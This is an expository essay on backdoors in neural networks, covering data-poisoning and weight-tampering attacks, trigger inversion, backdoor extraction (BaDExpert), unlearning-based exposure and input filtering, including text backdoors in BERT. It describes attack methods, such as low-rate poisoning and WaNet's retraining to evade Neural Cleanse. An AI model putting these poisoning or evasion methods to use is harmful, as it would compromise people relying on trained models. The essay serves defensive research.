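# Extracting a backdoor from a neural network, and whether a defense can avoid assuming a trigger type

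## Backdoors, triggers and the assumptions defenses make

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that handled ordinary signs well but labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a small yellow square on it. They then photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

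Training a network is expensive, so many users pay another company to do it or download a trained network and adapt it. Either way, the network they get may contain a backdoor. A careful user will test it on held-out examples, but those examples do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored network passes. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor.

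Most early defenses assumed what triggers look like and searched for something that matched. Newer defenses try to isolate the backdoor behavior itself instead of searching for the trigger. It is an open question whether this removes the need for an assumption or only replaces it with a different one.

### How a classifier acquires a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, which is the label that triggered inputs should receive. She stamps the trigger on a small number of training images, changes their labels to the target class and returns them to the training set. Training then runs as normal. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) writes the training loss as the sum of a loss over the benign examples and a loss over the poisoned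 ones, so a single set of weights has to fit both.

An attacker can implant a backdoor by poisoning very little of the training data. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They put a 3-by-3-pixel patch, covering 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels, in the bottom-right corner of 0.3% of the training images, or about 150. The trained network labelled 94.1% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as a network trained without poison, and assigned 100% of patched images to the target class.

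Those two percentages are the field's standard measures. Write M(x) for the class that model M outputs on image x, T(x) for the same image with the trigger applied, and t for the target class. Then:

- clean accuracy (CA) is the probability that M(x) = y, where y is the true label of an ordinary image x;
- attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that M(T(x)) = t, taken over images whose true label is not t.

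The second definition excludes images that already belong to the target class because they would count as successful attacks even if no backdoor existed. An attacker wants both CA and ASR to be high, while a defender wants to lower ASR and lose as little CA as possible.

An attacker who can modify the trained network does not need access to the training data. She can change the weights directly, for example by overwriting a small part of a clean network with a subnetwork that responds to her trigger. Xie and colleagues include this "subnet replacement" attack in their tests. Because the attack does not poison the training data, a defense that works by cleaning that data cannot stop it.

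This is one reason to study defenses that start from the model alone. In the threat model that Xie and colleagues adopt, the attacker supplies a trained network. The defender does not know how it was trained, what the trigger is, or whether there is a backdoor. Besides the network, she has only a clean set, which is a small collection of examples she trusts. The clean set had 2,000 images in the main CIFAR-10 experiments and about 6,000 for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes.

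A clean set is too small to train a good network from scratch, but the defender can use it to search for a trigger or to fine-tune the suspect network, which means continuing its training briefly. She can also use it for distillation, training a student model to imitate the outputs or internal features of a teacher model. Neural attention distillation, one of the defenses that Xie and colleagues use for comparison, combines fine-tuning and distillation. It fine-tunes the suspect network on clean images to obtain a teacher, then distills a student from that teacher in the hope that the backdoor does not transfer.

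### The main attack families

The small patch is the oldest kind of trigger and the easiest to picture. The attacker replaces the same few pixels with the same colours in every image.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the blended trigger in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They mix a whole second image k, such as a Hello Kitty picture or random noise, into the original image x as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where α sets how strongly k shows through. In a training set of about 600,000 face photographs, 115 poisoned samples could give an attack success rate above 80%. Blending slightly changes every pixel, which is hard to do in front of a camera, so they also tried wearable triggers, such as a particular pair of sunglasses.

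These attacks normally leave wrong labels in the training set, which a person checking the data might notice. Clean-label attacks avoid this, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats them and the mislabelling ("dirty-label") attacks as the two dominant families. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) poison only images that plausibly belong to the target class, and alter them so that their natural content is hard to learn from. The network then comes to rely on the trigger because it is the easier cue. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that poisons 0.05% of the training set, or 25 images in a set of 50,000, and requires the attacker to know only some representative examples of the target class.

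Input-specific attacks compute a different trigger for each image, so that no single pattern recurs across the poisoned examples.

Warping attacks distort the image instead of adding a pattern to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image very slightly using a fixed, smooth displacement field, so each pixel takes its colour from a point a short distance away. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network reached a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55%.

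Weight tampering, described above, differs from the others in how the attacker plants the backdoor, and it can go with various kinds of trigger.

In text, the trigger may be a rare word, a set phrase or a sentence structure. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes "no-overlap" attacks, in which the poisoned training sentences do not contain the trigger's words, yet the trained model still gives the attacker's output when those words appear in an input. A defender who searches the training data for suspicious phrases will therefore not find the trigger.

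Guo and colleagues observe that researchers build each backdoor defense against one kind of attack, and that it seldom performs well when the assumptions about the attacker change.

### Trigger inversion and the penalty on size

Trigger inversion means searching for an input change that reproduces the attacker's trigger. The reference method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, published in 2019. They describe a trigger by two objects. One is a pattern Δ, a full image of colours. The other is a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original. Applying the trigger to image x gives (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. For a candidate target class t, the method then solves

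minimise over m and Δ:  ℓ( t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ) ) + λ·|m|

over the clean images x. Here f is the suspect network and ℓ is the classification loss, which is low when the network assigns the altered images to class t. The term |m| is the sum of all the mask values, in effect the area of the trigger, and λ sets how heavily area counts. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the result still flips more than 99% of the clean images.

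The defense repeats the search for every class and compares the mask areas. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the others, the defense flags it as the target of a backdoor. The threshold is an anomaly index of 2, where the index is the mask area's distance from the median area divided by the typical distance from that median.

The test rests on two claims. The first is that if a trigger sends every image to class t, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the trigger, which follows from the definitions. The second is that the trigger is much smaller than the change needed to push every image into an innocent class. This is a claim about attackers, and Wang and colleagues support it by saying that an attacker who wants to avoid notice will keep the trigger small. Their experiments support the reasoning for the triggers they tried, since all six backdoored networks scored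 above 3 and the matching clean ones all scored below 2. But they tried only small triggers. Four of the networks had a white square covering about 1% of the image, and the other two had a square or a watermark covering 7%.

The penalty therefore builds in the assumption that triggers are small and local. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the 3 by 3 patch has a mask area of 9. A blended trigger at 20% strength fits the same formula, with Δ equal to the blended picture and m equal to 0.2 everywhere, but its mask area is 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, some 23 times as large. The search can represent this trigger, but the penalty steers it towards smaller masks. An area of roughly 205 also may not stand out from the areas that innocent classes require.

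No choice of m and Δ in the formula can reproduce a warping trigger, even with λ set to zero. A mask and a pattern put the same fixed colours into every image, whereas a warp moves colours that are already there, so its result depends on the image.

An attacker also does not need a small mask to hide a trigger, because the area a trigger covers does not measure how noticeable it is. Nguyen and Tran explained each attack to 40 people and asked them to tell altered traffic signs from untouched ones. The participants were wrong 28% of the time with warped images, and at most 7.7% of the time with any of four earlier attacks. They were wrong 7.4% of the time with patches, which cover the smallest area.

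Inversion can still detect some whole-image triggers, because the network may learn a different cue from the one the attacker intended. When Nguyen and Tran first trained their warping backdoor in the ordinary way, Neural Cleanse caught it. The recovered pattern was a scatter of isolated points. The network had learned pixel-level side effects of the warp instead of the warp itself, and those were small enough to find. Nguyen and Tran then added a "noise mode", in which they warped a further 20% of the training inputs with randomly perturbed fields but kept the correct labels. This forced the network to respond only to the chosen warp, and Neural Cleanse then classified their networks as clean on all four datasets.

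### The same assumption in recent methods

Some later researchers, aware of this weakness, made much looser assumptions about the trigger. In *DISTIL*, a 2025 paper, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues avoid searching over raw pixels because such a search tends to produce adversarial noise, a meaningless perturbation that fools clean and backdoored networks alike. They restrict the search by using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. At each step they adjust the picture to raise the suspect network's score for a target class and lower its score for a source class. They also add a little random noise each time so that fragile solutions don't survive. If the network assigns the finished picture to the target class with high probability (0.95, for instance), they accept it as a candidate trigger.

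This procedure still makes assumptions about the trigger, even though it uses no mask or area penalty. To score a network, Mirzaei and colleagues add the recovered picture to held-out images of the source class and measure how far the predictions move towards the target. This treats the trigger as one fixed pattern that has a similar effect on every image it is added to. Using a generator also limits the search to patterns that the generator can produce.

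On CIFAR-10, the method classified networks as clean or backdoored with 94.9% accuracy for patch triggers, 93.4% for blended triggers, 93.2% for an input-specific attack and 84.4% for warping. A fixed additive picture cannot reproduce a warp, so 84.4% is better than one might expect. It suggests that a backdoored network often has other shortcuts to the target class close to the intended one, and that finding any of them is enough to detect the backdoor. But accuracy was lowest for warping among the eleven attacks on that dataset, and an earlier inversion method that separates benign from backdoor features inside the network did slightly better on it, at 86.8%.

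In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) look for a backdoor's target class using low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen network. They train an adapter towards each class in turn and record how large the resulting change is and how well it aligns with the existing weights. If a backdoor has planted a shortcut to a class, that class should need only a small, well-aligned change. This step does not specify what a trigger looks like.

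Arazzi and Nocera's repair step makes assumptions about the trigger. Once they have a suspected class, they run the same optimisation as Neural Cleanse, with a mask, a pattern and a penalty on the mask's area. If the mask is compact, they assume they have found the real trigger. They stamp it on clean images, keep the correct labels and train the adapter until the network ignores it. If the mask is large and diffuse, they treat the reconstruction as a failure and briefly fine-tune on clean images instead. They reason that a trigger spread over the entire image overlaps with features that clean images also use, so ordinary training will disturb it. The mask was compact in about 71% of the settings they tested.

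The method therefore no longer relies on the old guess about the trigger to detect a backdoor, but still uses it to choose how to treat the network. This is a more careful use of the guess, since the method now has a fallback when the search fails. The results also do not simply favour compact triggers. After repair on CIFAR-100, a version of the benchmark with 100 classes, the average remaining ASR was 46.1% for patches and 17.7% for warps. The worst case was a whole-image trigger that the two authors trained specifically to evade their method. During repair, its ASR swung between 0 and 100% from one pass through the data to the next and never settled.

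The detection step also depends on the strength of the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the procedure included the true target among its candidates 96% of the time when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data, but only 42% of the time at 1%. The patch attack described earlier succeeded every time with 0.3% of the data poisoned.

### Extraction as the proposed alternative

Xie and colleagues propose extracting the backdoor from a network instead of searching for its trigger. In their account, a backdoored network contains a normal functionality, which labels ordinary inputs, and a backdoor functionality, which responds to the trigger. Extraction produces a second model, called a backdoor expert, that keeps the backdoor functionality and loses the normal one. They obtain it by gently fine-tuning a copy of the suspect network on deliberately mislabelled clean images. A defender can then use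 the expert to recognise triggered inputs without learning what the trigger is. Gu and colleagues had earlier described a similar division. They pictured the ideal backdoor as a separate network that detects the trigger and overrides the main one, and noted that a real attacker has to fit both into the same weights. Extraction tries to separate the two. According to Xie and colleagues, this frees the defense from inductive bias about trigger types, meaning built-in assumptions that determine which cases a method handles well.

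### Three senses of "trigger-agnostic"

Defenses claimed not to depend on the kind of trigger are often called "trigger-agnostic". The term can refer to three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

A defense is trigger-agnostic in design if its algorithm contains no description of a trigger, which one can check by reading the algorithm. Neural Cleanse is not trigger-agnostic, because its mask and pattern describe a trigger. The extraction procedure of Xie and colleagues is, because its only inputs are a network, a clean set, a learning rate and a number of steps. But being trigger-agnostic in design is little evidence that a defense works. Plain fine-tuning on clean images also meets the definition, and Xie and colleagues rely on it only to weaken a backdoor. The adapter test of Arazzi and Nocera meets it too, but when they tried the test on the clean-label attack from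 *Narcissus*, both versions identified the wrong class on three of four network types.

A defense is trigger-agnostic in tested performance if it does about equally well against every attack family in an evaluation, so the worst result matters more than the average. The design itself need not be trigger-agnostic. Mirzaei and colleagues build a fixed additive pattern into their score and still come within about ten points of even performance across the attacks on CIFAR-10. The evaluation is limited by its list of attacks, because even the attacks on a long list can share a property that nobody thought to vary. For instance, attack success rate is usually defined for a single target class, but an attacker can use several.

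The strongest claim is that a defense is trigger-agnostic by guarantee, meaning that its performance will hold for triggers no one has tried. Establishing this takes a proof, with stated conditions on the network, the data and the attacker, because experiments cover only the triggers tested. Xie and colleagues infer performance from design when they credit their success against twelve attacks to the absence of inductive bias on trigger types. But they also state that the defense "comes without any certified guarantee" and that most earlier defenses have the same limitation. A guarantee matters in practice because an attacker can read about the defense before choosing the trigger. After Neural Cleanse detected their first networks, Nguyen and Tran changed the training until it no longer did.

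## Experiments that separate the backdoor from normal behaviour

The case for extraction rests on experiments in which researchers train a backdoored network to misclassify ordinary images, then measure whether the backdoor survives. If clean accuracy (CA) collapses while the attack success rate (ASR) stays high, the resulting network is close to a backdoor expert. Three teams ran versions of this experiment between 2022 and 2024. The backdoor disappeared along with the normal behaviour in the earliest experiment but outlasted it in the other two.

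### The extraction algorithm

Starting from the suspect network M and the clean set, Xie and colleagues extract the backdoor as follows:

1. Copy M and call the copy B.
2. Draw a random batch of clean images and replace each true label y with (y + 1) mod C, where C is the number of classes. Every class takes the label of the next one, and the last class takes the label of the first.
3. Compute the classification loss ℓ of B (here the cross-entropy) against these wrong labels.
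4. Change the weights θ of B by one small step that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return B as the backdoor expert.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, η is 0.0001 and B goes once through 2,000 clean images in batches of 128, which makes 16 updates. The optimiser, Adam, typically moves each weight by about η or less per update, so few weights end up more than 0.0016 from where they started. The images do not contain the trigger, so none of these updates directly trains the network's response to it.

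Ideally, the defender would stop training once CA has collapsed and before ASR starts to fall. She can measure CA on her clean images, but she would need the trigger to measure ASR. Xie and colleagues therefore fix the length of training in advance and recommend a conservatively low learning rate. How low depends on the network. They used 0.000025 for a traffic-sign classifier, 0.000001 for a large vision transformer and 0.01 for the CIFAR-10 network they attacked by subnet replacement. When they varied the size of the clean set, they suggested picking a rate that leaves CA at about 40%.

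A defender can follow that advice without knowing anything about the trigger, but it works only if the backdoor is still intact when CA reaches 40%. The algorithm therefore replaces the assumption about triggers with the assumption that backdoors are harder to erase than normal behaviour.

The choice of wrong labels matters little. Xie and colleagues tried shifting the labels, giving each image a random wrong label, and using a "soft" label that gives the true class zero and every other class the same small value. The backdoor survived in all three cases. They chose shifting because stable settings were easier to find. Shifting teaches the network to put one ordinary class into the attacker's target class, which could be mistaken for a working backdoor. But on CIFAR-10 that is one of nine non-target classes, so it would produce an ASR of only about 11%.

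### The unlearning curves

To test whether the backdoor is harder to erase, Xie and colleagues repeated the extraction at different learning rates and plotted each expert's CA and ASR. They did this for 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. Nine insert the backdoor during training, using triggers including patches, a blended picture, clean-label triggers, input-specific triggers and warps. The other three insert it into an already trained network.

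At a learning rate of 0.0001, clean accuracy (CA) fell by about 50 points and attack success rate (ASR) barely moved, whichever attack had planted the backdoor. At 0.001, both could fall to roughly zero. Extraction therefore works only within a certain range of learning rates, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a defender sometimes has to lose some of the backdoor to remove more of the normal behaviour. They call the backdoor "slower" to unlearn, meaning that erasing it takes a higher learning rate.

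The range of attacks is the strongest part of this evidence. It includes warps, which a mask and a pattern cannot reproduce, and subnet replacement, which involves no poisoned data. The evidence is thinner beyond CIFAR-10 and the standard network, a ResNet-18. The curves for traffic signs, ImageNet and a second type of network (VGG-16) cover only the blended trigger, though the order was the same each time.

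A high ASR alone does not prove that a network still responds to a trigger, because a network that put every image in the target class would also have an ASR of 100%. But on CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally large, that network's CA would be only 10%. The expert for the patch attack lost about 50 points from a CA of 94.1%, so it still labelled more than 40% of clean images correctly. Most of those images belong to other classes, and the expert puts nearly all of them in the target class when the patch is added, so the trigger must be changing its output. The remaining normal behaviour makes the expert less pure, but it also makes the high ASR better evidence that the expert responds to the trigger.

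### Selective amnesia, where both behaviours disappear

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these curves. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, also fine-tuned backdoored networks on mislabelled clean images, but they did it to destroy the backdoor. In the forgetting step of their method, SEAM, they train on clean images with random wrong labels, redrawn on every pass, until accuracy falls below a threshold (20% for ten classes). In the recovery step, they train on correctly labelled images until the network regains 97% of its original accuracy. This is meant to restore the normal behaviour without the backdoor.

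SEAM worked well as a repair. With 50 images for forgetting and 5,000 for recovery, it cut the ASR of a CIFAR-10 network with a trigger that imitates a reflection from 100% to 2.1%, while CA fell only from 93.1% to 92.1%. It was less effective against a label-consistent attack but still brought ASR below 10%. Zhu and colleagues compared the layers of one network before and after forgetting and found that those near the output had changed most, while the early ones had largely kept their features. They attribute the fast recovery to this.

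In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues measured the forgetting directly. They trained a VGG-16 network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2,500 of which carried a polygon-shaped trigger. The network reached a CA of 92% and an ASR of 99%. They then retrained it for one pass on 1,000 clean images and varied how many had wrong labels, from 100 to all 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, CA and ASR both fell almost to zero, with ASR falling slightly faster.

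Xie and colleagues suggest that the two results differ "possibly" because of the learning rate. Their curves support this, since both behaviours vanished at a learning rate of 0.001. The earlier experiment also supports it, because it erased both behaviours in one pass through 1,000 images in batches of 256, which is only four updates. Each of those updates must have changed the network far more than any of the 16 updates in the extraction algorithm.

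The learning rate explains why both behaviours can vanish, but not why ASR fell first. The mixture of labels might explain the order. At most points on the curve from Zhu and colleagues, many of the 1,000 images still had correct labels, which kept training the normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The extraction algorithm has no correct labels to maintain CA. Other differences, such as the trigger and the share of poisoned data, may also have contributed, and finding out would take an experiment that changes one of them at a time.

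### Clean Unlearning and the exposure score

A third team reached the same goal by a different route. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, call the first stage of their defense "backdoor exposure" and then apply other defenses to the exposed network. Their preferred technique, Clean Unlearning, keeps the correct labels and runs training backwards. At each step it changes the weights so as to raise the loss on clean images. They write the objective as

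maximise over θ_c:  | L( f(x; θ_c ∪ θ_b), y ) − γ |

averaged over the clean images x with their true labels y. L is the cross-entropy loss, θ_c stands for the parameters behind the normal behaviour, θ_b for those behind the backdoor, and γ is a threshold that keeps the loss from growing without limit. Taken literally, the formula would push a loss below γ further down. The procedure that Li and colleagues describe is plain gradient ascent with a stopping rule: raise the loss, and stop when CA drops below 10%, the level of random guessing on ten classes, or when the loss exceeds γ = 40. They used 500 clean images.

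The experiments compared Clean Unlearning with three alternatives. Mislabelled fine-tuning (called "confusion fine-tuning" in the paper) trains on random labels and closely resembles the algorithm of Xie and colleagues. Pruning switches off the neurons most active on clean images. Weight perturbation multiplies certain weights by factors close to 1, choosing the factors that most increase the loss on clean images.

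To compare the four, Li and colleagues define an exposure score. They average ASR and CA over the first t passes of exposure and compute

score = (mean ASR − mean CA) / mean ASR.

Before any exposure, their network with a patch trigger had an ASR of 100% and a CA of 90.9%. Its score was (100 − 90.9)/100 = 0.091, which they report as 0.09. After Clean Unlearning the score was 0.91, so mean CA had dropped to 9% of mean ASR. The results over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 were:

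| Technique | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Unlearning | 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Weight perturbation | 0.88 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| Mislabelled fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Pruning | 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| No exposure | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.09 |

The score for mislabelled fine-tuning is the closest result to an independent replication of the unlearning curves. A different team used a quarter as many clean images and random labels instead of shifted ones, and CA again fell much further than ASR. The conditions were easier in one respect, because the attacker had poisoned 8 to 10% of the training data, compared with 0.3% for several of the attacks in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

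The ranking deserves less weight, because the score mostly measures how thoroughly a technique erases normal behaviour. The experts of Xie and colleagues, with a CA of about 44% and an ASR near 100%, would score about 0.56, below all four techniques, although their backdoors were almost intact. The score for pruning partly reflects targets that Li and colleagues set in advance. They looked for a pruning rate that left ASR above 90% and CA at almost 30%, which gives a score of 1 − 30/90, or 0.67. A real defender could not tune pruning this way, because she cannot see ASR.

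The formula also doesn't show damage to the backdoor. An ASR of 20% with a CA of 1.8% gives 0.91, the same as an ASR of 100% with a CA of 9%.

A more serious problem is that a network can get a perfect score without responding to the trigger at all. Suppose it puts every image from outside the target class into the target class, and every image from inside the target class somewhere else. Its CA is then zero, and its ASR is 100% because ASR counts only images from outside the target class. Li and colleagues describe something close to this when they list two properties of an exposed network, one of which is that it assigns any input to the attacker's target class. They make good use of this property to show the defender which class the attacker chose, but it also makes ASR poor evidence that an exposed network still responds to the trigger.

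Better evidence comes from using the exposed network as a detector. STRIP, an existing defense, overlays other images on an input and measures how much the network's predictions vary. Li and colleagues ran it on the original backdoored networks and then on the exposed ones. Its average AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, rose from 53.9%, barely above chance, to 90.9% after Clean Unlearning. STRIP could not distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones if the exposed networks no longer responded to the trigger, so some of that response must have survived.

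Li and colleagues also applied Clean Unlearning to BERT, a language model, after four text attacks. Accuracy fell sharply while ASR stayed roughly the same. But the two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, have only two classes, positive and negative reviews. If the target class is "positive", every misclassified negative review counts as a successful attack, so a network can have a high ASR without responding to the trigger. The image experiments are more informative because they have ten classes.

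### Why normal behaviour might go first

Xie and colleagues base their explanation on confusion training, a method for cleaning datasets that some of them had developed in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). The defender trains a network on a possibly poisoned training set and a small clean set at the same time, but gives the images in the clean set random wrong labels and a larger weight in the loss. The wrong labels prevent the network from learning to classify ordinary images, but it can still learn to link the trigger to the target class because the clean set contains no triggers. The defender then flags every example in the training set whose label the network still predicts. On CIFAR-10, this caught at least 96% of the poisoned examples in each of 11 attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones.

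Qi and colleagues analyse the method in a setting simple enough for a proof. There are two classes, −1 and +1, and each input x is a list of d numbers. Every number contains random noise with mean zero. On top of the noise:

- inputs of class −1 have an extra μ in positions 1 to k;
- inputs of class +1 have an extra μ in positions k + 1 to 2k;
- the trigger adds μ in positions 2k + 1 to 3k, and the target class is +1.

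The classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. The loss on an example with label y is exp(−y θ·x), so each training step adds a positive multiple of y·x to the weights θ.

Training on the poisoned data makes the weights negative in the first block of positions and positive in the second and third. Further training on clean examples with flipped labels undoes what the classifier learned about ordinary inputs. Inputs of class −1 labelled +1 raise the weights in the first block, and inputs of class +1 labelled −1 lower those in the second. In the third block, which holds the trigger, the clean examples contain only noise that averages out, so the weights stay roughly the same.

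Qi and colleagues state a theorem that assumes a small enough learning rate and far more input dimensions than training examples, a condition called overparameterisation. Under these assumptions, with high probability, there is a point in training at which the classifier still fits nearly all the poisoned examples but has stopped fitting nearly all the clean ones.

This argument covers only part of the case. It puts the trigger in positions that ordinary features do not use, so it assumes the independence we want to explain. That assumption does not fit a warp, which has no positions of its own. The theorem also concerns training that still includes the poisoned examples, which keep reinforcing the backdoor, while the extraction algorithm has no poisoned data. The toy model has only two classes, which causes the same problem as in the text experiments, because flipping the label of a class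 −1 input puts it in the target class. Once the poisoned examples are removed from the toy model, the trigger's weights do not decay on average at any learning rate, yet real networks lose their backdoors at a learning rate of 0.001. Qi and colleagues say that the analysis gives no security guarantee for deep networks in general.

The theory that Zhu and colleagues offer for SEAM can handle overlap between trigger and ordinary features. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network as linear in its weights near a given starting point. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the network's output on x with respect to its weights. After training on clean images X_F with wrong labels y_F, the change in output on any set of inputs X is approximately

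‖ φ(X) φ(X_F)ᵀ [ φ(X_F) φ(X_F)ᵀ + λI ]⁻¹ r ‖²,  with r = y_F − f(X_F).

Here λ is a small stabilising constant and I is the identity matrix. The residual r measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels it is now learning. With correct labels, r is almost zero, so ordinary fine-tuning leaves a backdoor largely intact. Zhu and colleagues argue that wrong labels make r as large as possible and so cause the most forgetting on every input, including triggered ones.

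But the product φ(X) φ(X_F)ᵀ matters too. It measures how much the inputs X and the clean images rely on the same weights in the same way. Zhu and colleagues argue that the recovery step does not bring the backdoor back because triggered inputs overlap little with clean ones, so training on clean images hardly affects them. If so, the forgetting step should also affect triggered inputs less than clean ones. Their theory thus implies the result that Xie and colleagues later found, at least for small weight changes, where the approximation is most accurate. However, the theory assumes that the overlap is small.

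Li and colleagues argue that we should expect little overlap because an attacker wants to keep CA high and so designs the backdoor to be independent of normal behaviour. This is reasonable for outputs, but the two behaviours could still share weights, because a network can detect a trigger with the same early features it uses to recognise a cat and still label ordinary cats correctly. The attacker's intentions also can't fully explain the pattern, since Xie and colleagues found it in natural backdoors, which networks pick up from clean data without any attacker.

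Part of the separation may have a simpler explanation. If a network assigns triggered images to the target class by a wider margin than it assigns ordinary images to theirs, then many small disturbances of the weights will break the normal behaviour first. Xie and colleagues partly separated clean accuracy from attack success rate with a single mislabelled image, which fits this explanation. One image carries little information about which features of all ten classes the network should forget, but training on it can disturb the weights that all ten classes depend on. Random weight changes of the same size would be a useful comparison.

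### Whether slower forgetting implies a separate component

The unlearning curves could look the same even if the backdoor were not a separate part of the network that extraction could isolate. Suppose both behaviours depend on a single weight w. The network labels ordinary images correctly only while w is above 0.8, but responds to the trigger while w is above 0.2. Gentle unlearning that lowers w to 0.5 destroys the normal behaviour and leaves the backdoor working, while stronger unlearning that lowers w to 0.1 destroys both. This matches the pattern at both learning rates.

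*Expose Before You Defend* describes exposure as turning a network with parameters θ_c ∪ θ_b into one with parameters θ_b alone. This notation can be misleading, because Li and colleagues state that the two sets may overlap, and a defender using Clean Unlearning cannot tell which parameters belong to which set. The defender applies gradient ascent to the whole network, and "θ_b" refers to whatever network results.

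*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) makes a stronger claim about structure but does not repeat the experiment. It treats the backdoor and the normal task as two distinct directions in the space of all weights. It fine-tunes a backdoored network on triggered data, takes the resulting change in the weights as the backdoor's direction, and subtracts it from the original network. This method needs examples of the trigger or a reconstruction of it, while the extraction algorithm needs only clean images. Such a direction can involve every weight in the network, so even if subtracting it removed the backdoor without affecting the normal task, that would not locate the backdoor in particular neurons.

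ASR is also limited because it measures the response to only one trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that after a network has unlearned one substitute trigger, a new search can find others that work. An expert that keeps its ASR on the attacker's original trigger may therefore respond to only some of the inputs that set off the backdoor in the original network.

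## Filtering inputs with the extracted backdoor, tested across attack families

A backdoor expert is a poor classifier because extraction destroys about half of its accuracy on ordinary images. Xie and colleagues instead use it to check inputs. Their complete defense, BaDExpert, leaves the suspect network M unchanged, backdoor included, and adds a filter that rejects inputs likely to carry a trigger. Anyone who later copies M and runs it without the filter gets a working backdoor.

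A filter also changes what the two standard measures mean. Xie and colleagues count a rejected triggered input as a failed attack and a rejected clean input as an error:

- CA is the probability that M labels a clean image correctly and the filter accepts it;
- ASR is the probability that M assigns a triggered image to the target class and the filter accepts it.

Under these definitions a filter can lower CA but never raise it.

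### From agreement to a confidence score

The simplest filter runs each input through both M and the expert B, and rejects it if they predict the same class. With a perfect expert, this would work without error, because the expert would output the target class for every triggered image that fools M and disagree with M on every ordinary image that M labels correctly.

Real experts fall short of this. The CIFAR-10 expert for the patch attack still labels more than 40% of ordinary images correctly, and M gets nearly all of those right too, so the agreement rule would reject roughly four in ten clean inputs. Xie and colleagues therefore use confidences, the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each class. If M assigns input x to class ỹ, let p_B be the expert's confidence in ỹ, where a high value is suspicious. Against the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, ranking inputs by p_B alone gave an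 AUROC of 96.8%.

The filter also uses a helper network (the "auxiliary model" in the paper), a copy of M fine-tuned on the clean set with correct labels to weaken the backdoor while keeping the normal behaviour. The learning rate is high enough that accuracy drops to about zero in the first pass or two, then recovers to around 80% with 2,000 images but only 60% with 1,000. Let p_H be the helper's confidence in ỹ. For a triggered input, p_H should be low because the helper no longer assigns such images to the target class. On the same blended attack, p_H alone gave an AUROC of 96.4%.

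The basic form of BaDExpert combines the two as

score = p_H / p_B

and rejects the input if the score is at or below a threshold α.

Xie and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which applies when an observation comes from one of two known distributions. The best test at any given false-alarm rate then divides the observation's probability under one distribution by its probability under the other and compares the result with a threshold. For p_H and p_B to serve as those probabilities, both networks must be well calibrated. Among images to which the helper gives 80% confidence in a class, 80% must belong to that class, and the expert's confidences must likewise match the label frequencies among triggered inputs. A defender can check the helper's calibration on clean images she has not trained on, but she has no triggered inputs with which to check the expert's.

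Even perfect calibration would not make the ratio optimal. A confidence is the probability of a label given the image, whereas the full likelihood ratio also depends on how common the image itself is among clean and triggered inputs:

P_clean(x, ỹ) / P_trig(x, ỹ) = [ P_clean(x) / P_trig(x) ] · [ P_clean(ỹ | x) / P_trig(ỹ | x) ]

The score estimates only the second factor. The first could be very informative, since ordinary photographs almost never contain the attacker's patch, but estimating it would require some description of the trigger. BaDExpert leaves it out to avoid assuming a trigger type.

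Since they cannot guarantee calibration, Xie and colleagues use a modified score in practice:

score = min( p_H / (γ·p_B),  (1 − p_B) / max(γ − p_H, 10⁻⁸) ),  with γ = 0.5

The first term is the old ratio with a constant added. The second is small when the expert's confidence in M's label is close to 100% and the helper's is below 50%.

In this example, the confidences and the threshold of 0.1 are invented. A photograph of a cat carries a trigger, and M labels it "dog". The expert gives "dog" a confidence of 0.96, and the helper gives it 0.02. The two terms are 0.02/(0.5 × 0.96) = 0.042 and (1 − 0.96)/(0.5 − 0.02) = 0.083. The smaller one, 0.042, is below the threshold, so the filter rejects the image.

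The next input is a clean photograph of a cat, which M labels "cat". The expert gives "cat" 0.30 and the helper gives it 0.85. The first term is 0.85/(0.5 × 0.30) = 5.7. The second is very large because its denominator contains 10⁻⁸. The score is 5.7, so the filter accepts the image.

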